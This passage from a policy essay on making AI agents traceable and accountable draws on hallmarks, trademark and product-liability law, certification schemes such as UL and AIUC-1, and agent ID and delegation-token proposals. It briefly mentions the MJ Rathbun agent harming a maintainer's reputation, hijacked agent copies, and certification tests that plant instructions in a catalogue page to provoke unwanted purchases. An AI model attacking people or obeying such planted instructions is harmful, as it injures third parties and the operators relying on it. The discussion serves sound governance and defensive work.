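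Officers generally checked the bread about once a month. *Judicium Pillorie (The Judgment of the Pillory)*, in Fordham's Medieval Sourcebook, sets out a procedure in which six sworn men collected a loaf of every sort, each with its owner's name written on it. Twelve jurors then answered questions about the town's bakers, including whether their bread was the right weight.

Officials could write a baker's name on a loaf they took from him themselves, but to trace a loaf that had already left the shop, they needed the baker to have marked it. *The assize of bread and ale, and divers other things*, a summary of the statutes printed under Henry VIII, required each baker to have "his proper mark on every sort of bread". The 1690 edition of Dalton's *The Country Justice*, a manual for magistrates, still listed the rule. An official who found a suspicious loaf on a stall could tell from the mark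 who had baked it, but he needed scales and the current price of wheat to know whether it was too light. The baker paid a fine for each of the first three offences and went to the pillory for the fourth.

Silver needed more elaborate marks because nobody can judge its purity by eye. *History of Hallmarking*, from the Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office, describes how London's marks accumulated. Under a statute of 1300, the "Guardians of the craft" went from shop to shop, testing the purity of silver and stamping a leopard's head on pieces that met the sterling standard of 92.5% silver. In 1363 Edward III added a maker's mark, which identified the goldsmith responsible for the piece. The date letter followed after 1478, when the Goldsmiths' Company became liable for fines if its own official, the Touch Warden, marked substandard silver. The letter changed every year, so it identified the warden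 in charge.

Suppose an inspector in 1490 tested a spoon and found too much copper in it. If the leopard's head mark was genuine, the spoon had wrongly passed its assay. The maker's mark identified the goldsmith who made it, and the date letter identified the warden who should have rejected it.

Tracing silver to its maker by its mark depended on somebody keeping records. By 1739 some goldsmiths were using their initials as a mark and others the first two letters of their surname, so Parliament ordered all of them to destroy their marks and register new ones at Goldsmiths' Hall. It hoped this would also help expose counterfeits. In 1757 it made counterfeiting a hallmark punishable by death, but forgery was still enough of a worry in 1844 that Parliament set new penalties. The records also didn't help trace silver that never reached the Hall. After a new tax on silver plate around 1720, many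 goldsmiths went to great lengths to avoid having their work properly marked.

### How marks came to attract customers

Neither the bakers' marks nor the maker's mark on silver began as advertising. Frank Schechter's *The Historical Foundations of the Law Relating to Trade-Marks* (1925), the standard account of where trademarks came from, traces them to two older kinds of mark. Merchants chose to put ownership marks on their goods so that they could reclaim the goods after a shipwreck or robbery. Production marks were compulsory and let a guild or town trace bad work to the craftsman and punish him.

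*Trademark Law* (Beebe, 2017) reprints an article by the legal scholar Mark McKenna that treats medieval marks as liabilities for the people who had to use them. The whole town shared a guild's reputation, and the guild forbade its members to compete with one another. It made them mark their goods so that it could find whoever was damaging that reputation. When a craftsman objected to someone copying his mark, he seems to have feared being blamed for goods he hadn't made.

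Makers' marks identified good craftsmen as well as bad ones, and buyers learned to look for the marks of good craftsmen. By the middle of the nineteenth century, according to American Heritage magazine, factories were selling to people who would never meet the manufacturer, and the commercial value of marks became obvious. Makers now had a reason to mark their goods voluntarily and to sue anyone who copied their marks.

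English judges traced the right to sue over a copied mark to a case of 1618, *Southern v. How*. In the best-known report, a clothier with a great reputation sued a rival for putting the clothier's mark on badly made cloth. That report is unreliable, and in another version the deceived customer brought the case. But judges in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries followed the version with the clothier, and the right to sue stayed with producers. In 1878 the court in *Levy v. Walker* held that it intervened "solely for the purpose of protecting the owner" of the business, not to stop the rest of the world from being misled.

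Trademark law gave the job of catching impostors to the makers who lost sales to them, since they already had a reason to do it. As a result, the law did little to ensure that an unhappy customer could find the maker.

### "Even if that source is unknown"

Suppose the supplier in the pump firm's dispute stamps its rubber seals "Dunnock". A dunnock is a bird with no connection to rubber, so the word is distinctive, meaning that buyers will take it as a sign of where the seals come from. "Leakproof" would be a weaker choice because it describes the product and rivals need the word too. The supplier could claim "Leakproof" as a trademark only after buyers associated it with a single seller.

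The supplier doesn't have to register its mark. Beebe (2018) notes in a later edition of *Trademark Law* that American federal law protects both registered and unregistered marks against uses likely to confuse consumers about the source of goods, although registration brings significant advantages. A rival selling "Dunnok" seals could therefore lose in court even if it hadn't copied the stamp exactly. The penalties for counterfeits are harsher. If the counterfeiting is deliberate, a US court can award the owner up to $2 million per mark for each type of goods, without proof of how much the owner lost.

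None of this requires the buyer to know who the supplier is. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* defines a trademark as something that distinguishes one seller's goods from another's and shows where they come from, "even if that source is unknown". Congress added the quoted phrase in 1984, according to the Code's notes. If the pump firm's last box of Dunnock seals held up well, its storekeeper can order another and expect it to come from the same source, even if she doesn't know which company that is.

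A trademark in this sense resembles the GitHub account behind the MJ Rathbun agent. Matplotlib's maintainers could refuse the account's next request without knowing who owned it, just as the storekeeper can stop buying Dunnock. But if a Dunnock seal fails and floods a basement, she needs a company to claim against. If the mark is registered, the public register names its owner, which will usually get her further than a GitHub account would have got Shambaugh.

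### Why an anonymous source is still useful

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for used cars explains what happens when buyers can't judge quality. The seller of a good car can't prove that it is good, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then decline to sell, which lowers the average quality, and the price falls again. The same could happen with seals if those that last two years looked identical to those that last two months. Akerlof listed brand names among the remedies, partly because a disappointed customer can retaliate by refusing to buy anything else with that name on it.

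In their 1987 economic analysis of trademark law, William Landes and Richard Posner focused on the time a mark saves buyers. A buyer who was happy with Dunnock seals doesn't have to test every other seal before buying again. The mark saves time only if quality stays consistent, so the owner of a valuable mark has a reason to maintain that quality.

Beebe cites an estimate that the Coca-Cola brand was worth $73.1 billion in 2016, when the company's fixed assets came to about $10.6 billion. A company with such a valuable brand would lose far more by selling dangerous drinks than it could save on ingredients, even if no customer ever sued.

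The argument depends on the name being hard to replace. A seller who can quickly switch from a disgraced name to a new one loses very little, and setting up a new agent account takes minutes. The argument also works best for repeat customers, who can take their business elsewhere. Shambaugh could not do that because he was never a customer of whoever ran MJ Rathbun.

### Lending a mark to someone else

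Many products sold under a famous name are made by another company that pays to use it. American law allows this, but the U.S. Code gives the owner the benefit of a licensee's use only if the owner controls "the nature and quality of the goods or services". If the supplier let three factories stamp "Dunnock" on whatever rubber they liked, buyers could no longer predict anything about the rubber from the name, and the supplier could lose its rights to the name.

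In *Barcamerica v. Tyfield Importers* (2002), the Ninth Circuit held that Barcamerica had abandoned its mark "Leonardo Da Vinci" because it had licensed the mark to a winery and done nothing meaningful to hold the wine to any standard. The contract gave Barcamerica no right to inspect the wine, and the man behind the company relied on occasional informal tastings and the winemaker's reputation. The ruling did not require proof that the wine was bad.

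Model developers are in a comparable position when other companies build agents on their models and market them under the model's name. In Arbel and colleagues' hypothetical break-in, the logs contain the name "Claude 6.1-Agent", which leads to a developer that may never have seen the agent. If AI companies had to supervise every agent that traded under their names or else lose the names, investigators could infer more from a name in the logs. Trademark law doesn't go quite that far. The mark's owner risks losing only the right to exclude others from using it. That is a serious loss for a business that depends on its brand, but it doesn't compensate anyone the agent has harmed.

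### Who pays when the product does harm

Compensation comes from product liability, the law on who pays for damage caused by defective goods. Under this law, an injured person can use the name on a product to pursue a claim.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules dating from 1985. Its definition of "manufacturer" includes anyone who presents themselves as a product's maker by putting their name, trademark or other distinguishing feature on it. A supermarket that sells another company's kettle under its own brand is therefore liable for defects as if it had made the kettle, and a customer can bring a claim against it without finding the factory.

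If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU are also liable. If there is neither, the company that stores and dispatches the goods can be liable. The most interesting rule for agents applies when no such firm in the EU can be identified. The injured person can then ask the distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within one month is itself liable.

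The second option lets the injured person trace the product back through its sellers. Shop A names wholesaler B, and B has a month to name importer C or pay. No seller has to prove where the product originally came from, as long as each can name its own supplier. The rule makes sellers keep records and discourages them from buying from strangers, without the need for inspections.

According to Conventus Law, the same one-month rule applies to an online marketplace only if it presented the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was the seller. A marketplace can avoid the rule by making clear that it is only hosting someone else's offer.

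The United States requires online marketplaces to check some sellers in advance. The INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, makes marketplaces collect and verify bank, tax and contact details from high-volume sellers, defined as those with at least 200 sales of new consumer goods, worth at least $5,000 in total, within twelve months. Marketplaces must generally also give buyers the name and contact details of sellers with $20,000 or more in yearly sales. These checks are much stronger than GitHub's requirement of a valid email address for a machine account.

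### Software under the new European rules

The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May. Without the correction, neither directive would have covered a product first sold on 9 December, because the old one covers only earlier products.

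The new directive expressly counts software as a product. Suppose a woman in Lyon buys an AI assistant for her home computer, and a defect makes it delete her family photographs. The directive covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes, so she could claim the cost of recovering the files and, if French law allows it, compensation for her distress. If the box or download page shows only a brand, the brand's owner may be liable as the manufacturer.

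She would have to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the loss, which is difficult when the evidence is in a company's logs. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once she has made a plausible case. If the company doesn't disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can rebut this. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if she shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove.

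The pump firm and its supplier could not recover anything under the directive. It covers only damage suffered by natural persons, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The loss from a mistaken order for 4,000 seals is an ordinary commercial loss, which would have to be settled under contract law.

The directive also excludes free and open-source software that its developers make or supply outside commercial activity. The exclusion protects volunteers like Shambaugh, who might otherwise stop giving their work away. Unfortunately, it may also cover some of the free programs that people use to run agents.

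### What carries over to AI agents

The one-month rule looks like the most useful idea to borrow. A law could give a hosting company a month to name an agent's operator to an injured person, and make the company liable for the agent if it didn't. The company would then start checking who its customers were, and could decide how thorough to be. Such a rule might have helped Shambaugh if it also covered platforms such as GitHub and harm to reputation.

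Such a rule would threaten anonymity in a way that the rule for kettles doesn't. A kettle distributor has to respond to a simple request from the injured person, with no court involved. If GitHub had to do the same, anyone who claimed to be a victim could try to unmask an anonymous programmer, and GitHub would have a financial reason to give up the name. McKenna notes that the compulsory marks of the guild system helped the Crown to police heresy in the printing trade. A rule for agents that post text would therefore need the court procedure that *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* requires, but something closer to the rule for kettles would probably be enough for an agent that buys things.

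The date letter is also worth copying. If a company vouches for an agent's operator without checking properly, the record should show who approved the operator and when, and the company should share the cost of any harm the agent causes. Otherwise, the cheapest and least careful checker will attract the most customers.

But the comparison with spoons is weaker for agents, because much of what an agent does depends on what happens after the sale, including the instructions its operator writes and the web pages it reads. A loaf had its final weight when it left the oven, so the baker was the right person to blame. A maker's mark on the purchasing agent would have led the seal supplier to a software developer, when the supplier wanted to bill the pump firm. An agent therefore needs a mark for its operator as well as one for its maker. The directive partly addresses this by keeping manufacturers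 responsible for software updates within their control and by requiring courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. It does not make whoever gives an agent a bad instruction responsible for the result.

Copying causes a different problem, because a copied agent has exactly the same name as the original. A forger of hallmarks had to cut a metal punch, and small errors could expose the forgery. In 1822 London's marks changed without any public announcement, apparently to catch forgers still using the old design. A digital signature stops a stranger who copies only an agent's name, but a thief who copies the whole agent may also get the private key, and can use it until the pump firm notices and replaces it. Even without a thief, if an agent starts seventeen copies of itself with the same key, the supplier can find the firm but can't tell which copy placed the order.

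Operators can also alter an agent after someone else has approved it. Goldsmiths did the same with silver, and the penalties of 1844 covered people who changed a piece after the assay office had marked it. Similarly, under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Unless other safety rules set a different threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard.

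That definition fits a factory machine better than an agent like MJ Rathbun. OpenClaw's developers intended people to rewrite SOUL.md, the agent's personality file, so a rewrite may not count as a substantial modification. Even if it did, the operator would become the manufacturer only by supplying the agent to others commercially or using it commercially, and this operator described the project as a social experiment. Shambaugh would probably have had no claim anyway, because the directive covers medically recognised psychological injury but not reputational damage.

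## Certification marks and trust seals

A trademark helps buyers return to a maker they already trust, but a certification mark is more useful when they have never heard of the maker. Its owner sets a standard, and other companies put the mark on goods or services that meet it. The leopard's head on London silver is an old example. *What is a certification mark?* (2017), a blog post on American law, gives a newer one from the Orthodox Union, a non-profit that certifies kosher food. Its mark, a U inside a circle, lets shoppers buy kosher biscuits without investigating the factory. Other certification marks cover where a product comes from, how it was made or whether union members did the work.

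### How a certifier can lose its mark

American law puts duties on certifiers that ordinary trademark owners don't have. Under the federal statute, as published by GovInfo, a challenger can ask for the cancellation of a certification mark at any time if its owner:

- does not control how others use the mark, or cannot legitimately do so
- produces or markets the goods or services that carry the mark
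- lets others use the mark for anything other than certifying
- discriminates by refusing to certify someone who meets the standard

The first ground resembles the rule under which Barcamerica lost its wine trademark. The second keeps certifiers from competing with the companies they judge, since a kettle maker that also certified kettles would be tempted to fail its rivals' products. A certifier may still advertise its programme, according to Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can apply to cancel a mark. Under the fourth ground, a certifier has to accept every applicant that qualifies, whereas the owner of an ordinary trademark such as "Dunnock" can refuse a licence to anyone it dislikes.

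Cancelling a certification mark is a poor remedy for a company that the certifier wrongly rejected, because it eliminates the mark the company wants to use. Rubin (2019), in a law review note on states that act as certifiers, describes a gap between rights and remedies for many violations of the rules on certification marks.

### Underwriters Laboratories

Fire insurers helped create the best-known American safety mark, that of Underwriters Laboratories (UL). They sent an electrical engineer, William Henry Merrill, to examine the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, and backed him when he founded UL the following year. Insurers paid for the damage when bad wiring caused fires, so they had a direct interest in accurate tests.

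A manufacturer that wants the UL mark on a kettle sends samples to UL and pays for testing. UL's engineers check the samples against a published safety standard, for example by letting a kettle boil dry to see whether it catches fire. If the kettle passes, UL records how the manufacturer built it. Inspectors then visit the factory unannounced, usually several times a year, and compare the kettles on the production line with that record. If the manufacturer has switched to a cheaper thermostat, it has to fix the problem or stop using the mark.

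These visits matter because UL can test only a tiny share of what carries its mark. In 2009 it tested almost 90,000 products and authorised the mark on 20 billion items from over 66,000 manufacturers, according to *Intermediaries Revisited*, a law professor's paper on certifiers' incentives. Manufacturers accept this scrutiny because many shops won't stock uncertified appliances, and American electrical codes and workplace rules often require certification by a recognised laboratory.

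The UL mark also helps people trace the manufacturer, even if the kettle carries only a shop's brand. It usually comes with a file or control number that they can look up in UL's public directory.

### Can a certifier bend its own standard?

Fromer (2017) argues in *The Unregulated Certification Mark(et)* that the law gives certifiers far too much freedom. Her opening examples are a kosher restaurant in Manhattan, a Swiss watchmaker and an independent film about a serial killer, all of which certifiers excluded in ways that seem to have little to do with protecting consumers. The Orthodox Union objected to the restaurant's name, Jezebel, rather than its food.

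Fromer points out that certifiers can keep their standards vague, which lets them turn away businesses that appear to qualify. They can also redefine a clear standard to shut out a particular competitor. Both tactics weaken the rule against discriminatory refusal, because an applicant has to show that it meets the standard, which is hard when the standard is vague or has just changed. Fromer wants the law to regulate the procedures certifiers use to write standards and decide applications, with antitrust law addressing abuses those rules don't prevent.

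Rubin reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about state governments, which certify things such as local produce. She thinks the statute restricts them so much that courts, agencies and Congress should give them more latitude. Both conclusions could be right, because state governments, unlike private certifiers, answer to voters.

Another reply is that certifiers depend on their reputations and would ruin themselves by abusing their marks. *Intermediaries Revisited* calls the size and longevity of the leading private certifiers impressive. But survival is weak evidence of accuracy, since two of its examples, Standard & Poor's and Moody's, kept most of their business after giving top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008.

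The better reply to Fromer is that certifiers need some discretion. UL could not have written a standard for lithium batteries before anyone sold them, and people find new ways to attack AI agents every few months. A certifier that had to defend each change to its standard in a lengthy procedure would fall behind. Requiring it to publish its standard and give reasons for a rejection would delay it much less and would address most of Fromer's complaint.

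Fromer is mainly worried about certifiers that keep good applicants out. TRUSTe had trouble keeping bad ones out.

### The TRUSTe privacy seal

TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites displayed to reassure visitors about how they handled personal data. Microsoft and eBay used it, and by 2006 Direct Revenue did too, a company that installed advertising software without users' consent and disguised it as a printer driver to prevent its removal.

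Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether that was an isolated case. For about half a million of the web's most popular sites, he compared TRUSTe's membership list with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a new email address in each web form and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers, scanned for spyware and looked for scams. Edelman counted a site as untrustworthy if it failed these tests. He repeated the comparison for a rival privacy seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau.

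| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the least trustworthy sites are the most eager to get a seal. A site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses has the most to gain from looking safe, and TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' own reports.

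Edelman also worked out when a seal should make a rational visitor more confident that a site is trustworthy. By Bayes' rule, it should do so only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have the seal than untrustworthy ones. In his data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, against 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who saw it should have become slightly more suspicious.

SiteAdvisor's tests did not match TRUSTe's rules, which covered privacy and allowed a site to send its members hundreds of emails a week. Edelman accepts this but argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. He disclosed that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Sites with forms and downloads have more ways to fail an automated test and may also be more likely to buy a seal, which could explain the association, but it held when he looked only at such sites. The BBBOnLine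 result is much weaker because it depends on three bad sites.

TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study, calling its certification process rigorous and saying that 12% of applicants failed. It also said that one of the four sites Edelman had named was on its customer list only because of a database error, and that two others, including Direct Revenue, were no longer in the programme. An employee added in the comments that some companies had left because Edelman pointed them out, which supports his argument that TRUSTe wasn't finding them itself.

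TRUSTe had reported only two revocations in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Members paid up to $7,999 a year, so revoking a certification would have cost TRUSTe money. Its terms also told visitors not to rely on its certifications. BBBOnLine checked applicants more carefully but worked slowly. It had issued only 631 privacy seals, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

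In November 2014 the FTC acted on a narrower failure, alleging that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual recertification reviews it had promised. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its process. The FTC (2015) unanimously approved the final order the following March.

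Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC* (2014) quotes the response of TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, that the missed reviews were under 10% of the total and that most of the affected clients had two-year contracts and were reviewed at renewal. His explanation makes the lapse look less serious, but the penalty was also small, at under $200 per missed review.

### A true certificate for "Stripe, Inc"

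Website certificates failed in a different way. An ordinary certificate names only a web address, and anyone who controls the address can get one. In 2007 certificate authorities, the companies that issue certificates, introduced a more expensive kind called extended validation. The authority checked that a company legally existed and that the applicant could act for it, and browsers displayed the company's name beside the web address, often in green.

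In December 2017, security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company named "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. The payments company Stripe is registered in Delaware, and American states keep separate registers, so both companies could use the name. Carroll then bought an extended validation certificate. He spent $177 and less than an hour of his time. Apple's Safari browser hid the web address and displayed only the company name, so visitors to his page saw what they would have expected from the real Stripe.

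The certificate was accurate, and the authority had done the checks it promised. But visitors needed to know whether this was the Stripe they were familiar with, and the certificate didn't show that. Google's researchers later hid the company name from some Chrome users in a large experiment and found that most measures of their behaviour didn't change. Safari dropped the name from its address bar in 2018, and Chrome and Firefox moved it to a panel behind a click in 2019.

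The same certificate looks more useful for tracing a website after a fraud. It contains the company's registration number and place of registration, which would have led to Carroll's company in Kentucky. A fraudster could have hidden behind a straw director, but Shambaugh would still have welcomed a registration number. Software also reads such numbers more reliably than people read names. If the seal supplier's ordering system had the pump firm's registration number on file, it could reject an agent from a company of the same name in another state.

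### DigiNotar and the public logs

Browsers trust many certificate authorities, and in 2011 any one of them could issue a working certificate for any website. That summer an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's domains. Somebody used it to intercept the traffic of Gmail users, mostly in Iran. The security firm Fox-IT counted about 300,000 IP addresses that had probably encountered it.

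DigiNotar found the intrusion in July and revoked some of the certificates, but didn't warn the public. The attack came to light in late August, when a Gmail user in Iran asked about a warning in Chrome. Chrome displayed the warning because DigiNotar wasn't on its built-in list of the authorities Google used. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and it was bankrupt by 20 September.

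DigiNotar's ruin was about as heavy a penalty as a certifier can face for a mistake. But the prospect of ruin also gave the company a reason to keep quiet, so heavy penalties work badly unless outsiders can discover the mistake themselves.

Google engineers proposed a remedy called Certificate Transparency, published as an experimental internet standard in 2013. Before issuing a certificate, an authority submits it to public logs. Each log returns its operator's signed promise to publish the entry, normally within 24 hours. The website presents these promises along with its certificate, and Chrome has rejected new certificates without them since 2018.

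The logs use a structure called a Merkle tree to make tampering visible. A log computes a short code, or hash, from each certificate, then hashes these codes together in pairs, repeating until a single hash covers the whole list. Changing or deleting an old entry would change that final hash, so anyone who saved an earlier one can detect the tampering. Checking that one certificate is in a list of a billion takes only about thirty hashes.

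A log lets the owner of a web address look for certificates it never requested, though it doesn't prevent false certificates. In September 2015 Google found an extended validation certificate for google.com that it hadn't requested, issued by Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec. Further problems followed, and by late 2018 Chrome had stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates. The method depends on somebody checking the log, which is easier for Google than for a small firm.

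### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is the most developed attempt at a certificate for AI agents. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million from investors including an Anthropic co-founder to build insurance, audits and certification for agents. The company's name and its plan to combine testing with insurance are both reminiscent of Underwriters Laboratories.

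AIUC-1 has about fifty requirements, some of them optional. AIUC reproduces them in its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The tests cover false statements, harmful output and attempts to make an agent use its tools without authority. For the purchasing agent, a tester might plant instructions in a catalogue page to see whether the agent would order goods nobody wanted. Outside auditors check the applicant's policies and records, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The certificate lasts twelve months, with new tests every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, a company whose customer-service agent has passed.

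KPMG says the other certified companies include the legal AI company Harvey and the coding companies Cursor and Lovable. More than 900 tests of KPMG's own agent, which interviews staff to record their expertise, found no critical or major vulnerabilities, CFO Dive reported. CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reports that BlackLine, which makes financial software, was certified in November.

Applicants pay for certification, as they do at UL, but a certificate can still have value. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, observe that sellers want certification as a signal, which means that a seller who could easily get a certificate and hasn't also reveals something. However, a certifier that depends on applicants' fees needs some reason to reject applicants.

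AIUC does far better than TRUSTe on testing, because it tries to break the agent instead of relying on the applicant's description. Its independence is more doubtful. The security executive Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, while the applicant picks its auditor. He compares this arrangement to that of the credit rating agencies. According to Schellman, the first accredited auditor, AIUC's staff also help applicants find and fix gaps before the audit. The American rule that certifiers can't produce the goods they certify wouldn't prevent any of this, since AIUC sells insurance, not agents.

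AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified bad agents. This incentive is the best feature of the design, and fire insurers had a similar interest in UL's tests. How well it works depends on how much of the risk AIUC keeps rather than passes to other insurers, and on which losses the policies cover. An insurer that pays only its customers has little reason to worry about harm to a stranger like Shambaugh.

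Quarterly tests are sensible because agents change fast, but Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for the latest results. It is too early to judge whether AIUC will withdraw certificates from paying customers. Outside oversight may grow through a joint assurance certification that AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, announced in October 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA already governs SOC 2, a widely used review of companies' security controls, so it has experience supervising auditors it doesn't employ.

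AIUC-1 would help the seal supplier more with quality than with tracing. If the pump firm's agent came from a certified vendor, the supplier could expect that somebody had tested it for unauthorised purchases and that its logs recorded the order. But Fin's guide describes the badge as something to put in a website footer or sales material, where it doesn't connect a particular order to a particular agent. Like a maker's mark, the badge also identifies the vendor, not the pump firm. AIUC warns that certifying a provider doesn't show that a customer has set the product up properly.

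The AIUC-1 standard could do more to make agents identifiable. AIUC recommended to the Financial Stability Board that every agent covered by an assessment should have "a unique, attributable identity". But in AIUC-1, giving each agent an identity that others can verify cryptographically is only an optional control.

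## Agent IDs and credentials for delegated authority

AIUC-1 makes verifiable agent identities optional, and a vendor that adopted them would still have to decide what an identity should contain. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, worked on that question in three papers with varying co-authors in 2024 and 2025.

### One ID for each running copy

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggested attaching an identifier to some of an agent's outputs, for example as a line in each request it sends to a website. They left open which outputs should have an identifier, who should see it, and whether it should identify a particular agent or only show that an agent was involved.

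In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose an ID for each instance of an AI system, meaning one running copy with its own user and history. One chat session with ChatGPT is an instance, and so is one run of the pump firm's purchasing agent. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the maintenance record of a particular Boeing 747.

An ID for the model alone would be too coarse, because copies of the same model behave differently. Users give them different instructions, and an attacker may have hijacked one copy but not another. The proposed identifier therefore has one part for the system and one for the instance. The pump firm's agent might be "partsbuyer-2.3:7f41", and every copy of that version would share the "partsbuyer-2.3" part.

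It is sometimes hard to decide when a new instance begins. Under the paper's proposal, a saved session would keep its ID when the user reopens it, since its past incidents are still relevant. If a user asks for a second answer and continues from both, each branch would get a new ID with a link to the original. But a user could paste an old session into a new one and leave its record of incidents behind. To detect that, the company running the agent might have to compare its users' inputs, which the paper describes as too invasive for most purposes.

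### What an ID contains and who can read it

The paper suggests that an ID start with the system card (the developer's description of the system), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any agents that started this one or that it started. It could also list certificates such as AIUC-1. Incident records need careful reading because they may cover one instance, one user or every copy of a system. Forty complaints about a single copy of the purchasing agent would be alarming, but forty across a million copies might not be.

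That list does not include the operator's name, so an ID may not lead to anyone responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) treats linking an agent to a verified person or company as a separate task. The ID can then include that link along with the agent's certificates. Several parties might belong on the record, including the employee who uses an agent, the manager who reviews its work and their employer.

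The name doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for legal action, as internet providers do with their customers' details. The seal supplier might see only the agent's certificates and confirmation that a real company is responsible for the agent, while a regulator could also get the company's name.

The supplier also needs a reason to trust the ID. *IDs for AI Systems* considers three attacks. Someone could alter an ID on its way to the supplier, invent one, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections guard against alteration, and the issuer's digital signature guards against invented IDs. Guarding against the use of a genuine ID by a different agent requires a cryptographic link between the ID and each message the agent sends.

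A genuine ID can still contain wrong information. By April 2024 OpenAI had released newer versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, so an ID that linked to the card would have been out of date.

### Who would demand an ID

One of the paper's examples is a scammer whose agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps at different AI companies, and has them phone victims. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID in its call records. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent, and from there to its user. The paper acknowledges that the police could try tracing IP addresses instead, so IDs might only save them time.

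IDs could do more than access keys to stop an agent that misbehaves on many websites. A website can cancel the access key it gave an agent, but this doesn't stop the agent from using other sites. If all the sites saw the same ID, they could report it to the company running the agent, which could shut the agent down.

Governments could require IDs for large payments, since they already require identity checks on people who make them. Websites could limit how fast agents without IDs send requests, and large companies could avoid dealing with those agents. Web browsers put similar pressure on sites to adopt encrypted connections by warning users about sites that lacked them. For now, the authors recommend only limited trials and think services should keep admitting agents without IDs.

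Scammers won't voluntarily adopt IDs or credentials. The usual reply is that counterparties can refuse agents without IDs, which leaves scammers with fewer places to operate. This works well if a business deals with agents separately from human customers. For example, the seal supplier could set up an ordering service for agents that accepts only those with credentials.

Refusing agents without IDs works much less well on a website that also serves people, because such an agent can pose as a human customer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests using puzzles like CAPTCHAs, which are meant to tell people from software, as a stopgap, but acknowledges that CAPTCHAs tend to be unreliable. Refusal also doesn't help someone like Shambaugh, whom an agent attacked on its own website.

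A strict rule would also exclude honest people who run agents on their own computers and have no company to issue them an ID. The 2024 paper suggests helping them through a service modeled on Let's Encrypt, which automated certificates for websites. An ID that anyone can get automatically would prevent their exclusion, but it would reveal little about who they are.

### A signed grant for the purchasing agent

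An ID also doesn't show what the pump firm allowed its agent to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds this information by extending two systems behind many website logins. OAuth 2.0 lets people give one service limited access to their account at another. For example, a calendar can fetch flight times from an airline. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth to let a website accept a login from a provider such as Google.

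For the pump firm, the process would go like this:

1. The storekeeper logs in to the provider, which issues an ID token, a signed statement about who she is. Ordinary logins already use these.
2. She registers the purchasing agent with the provider, and the agent gets a token of its own. The company that supplies the agent could do this in the background.
3. She signs a delegation token, which refers to the first two tokens and sets out what the agent may do and until when.
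4. The agent presents its credentials to the supplier, whose software checks the signatures and compares the order with the limits.

With invented entries, the credentials might look like this:

| Credential | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Person | The storekeeper's work account at the pump firm |
| User's ID token | Signed by | The login provider |
| Agent-ID token | Agent | partsbuyer-2.3:7f41 |
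| Agent-ID token | Public key | The key for checking this agent's signatures |
| Delegation token | Refers to | Hashes of the other two tokens |
| Delegation token | Task | Buy rubber seals for the storeroom |
| Delegation token | Spending cap | $500 an order |
| Delegation token | Expiry | Friday, 6 p.m. |
| Delegation token | Revocation | A web address for checking whether the grant still stands |
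| Delegation token | Signed by | The storekeeper |

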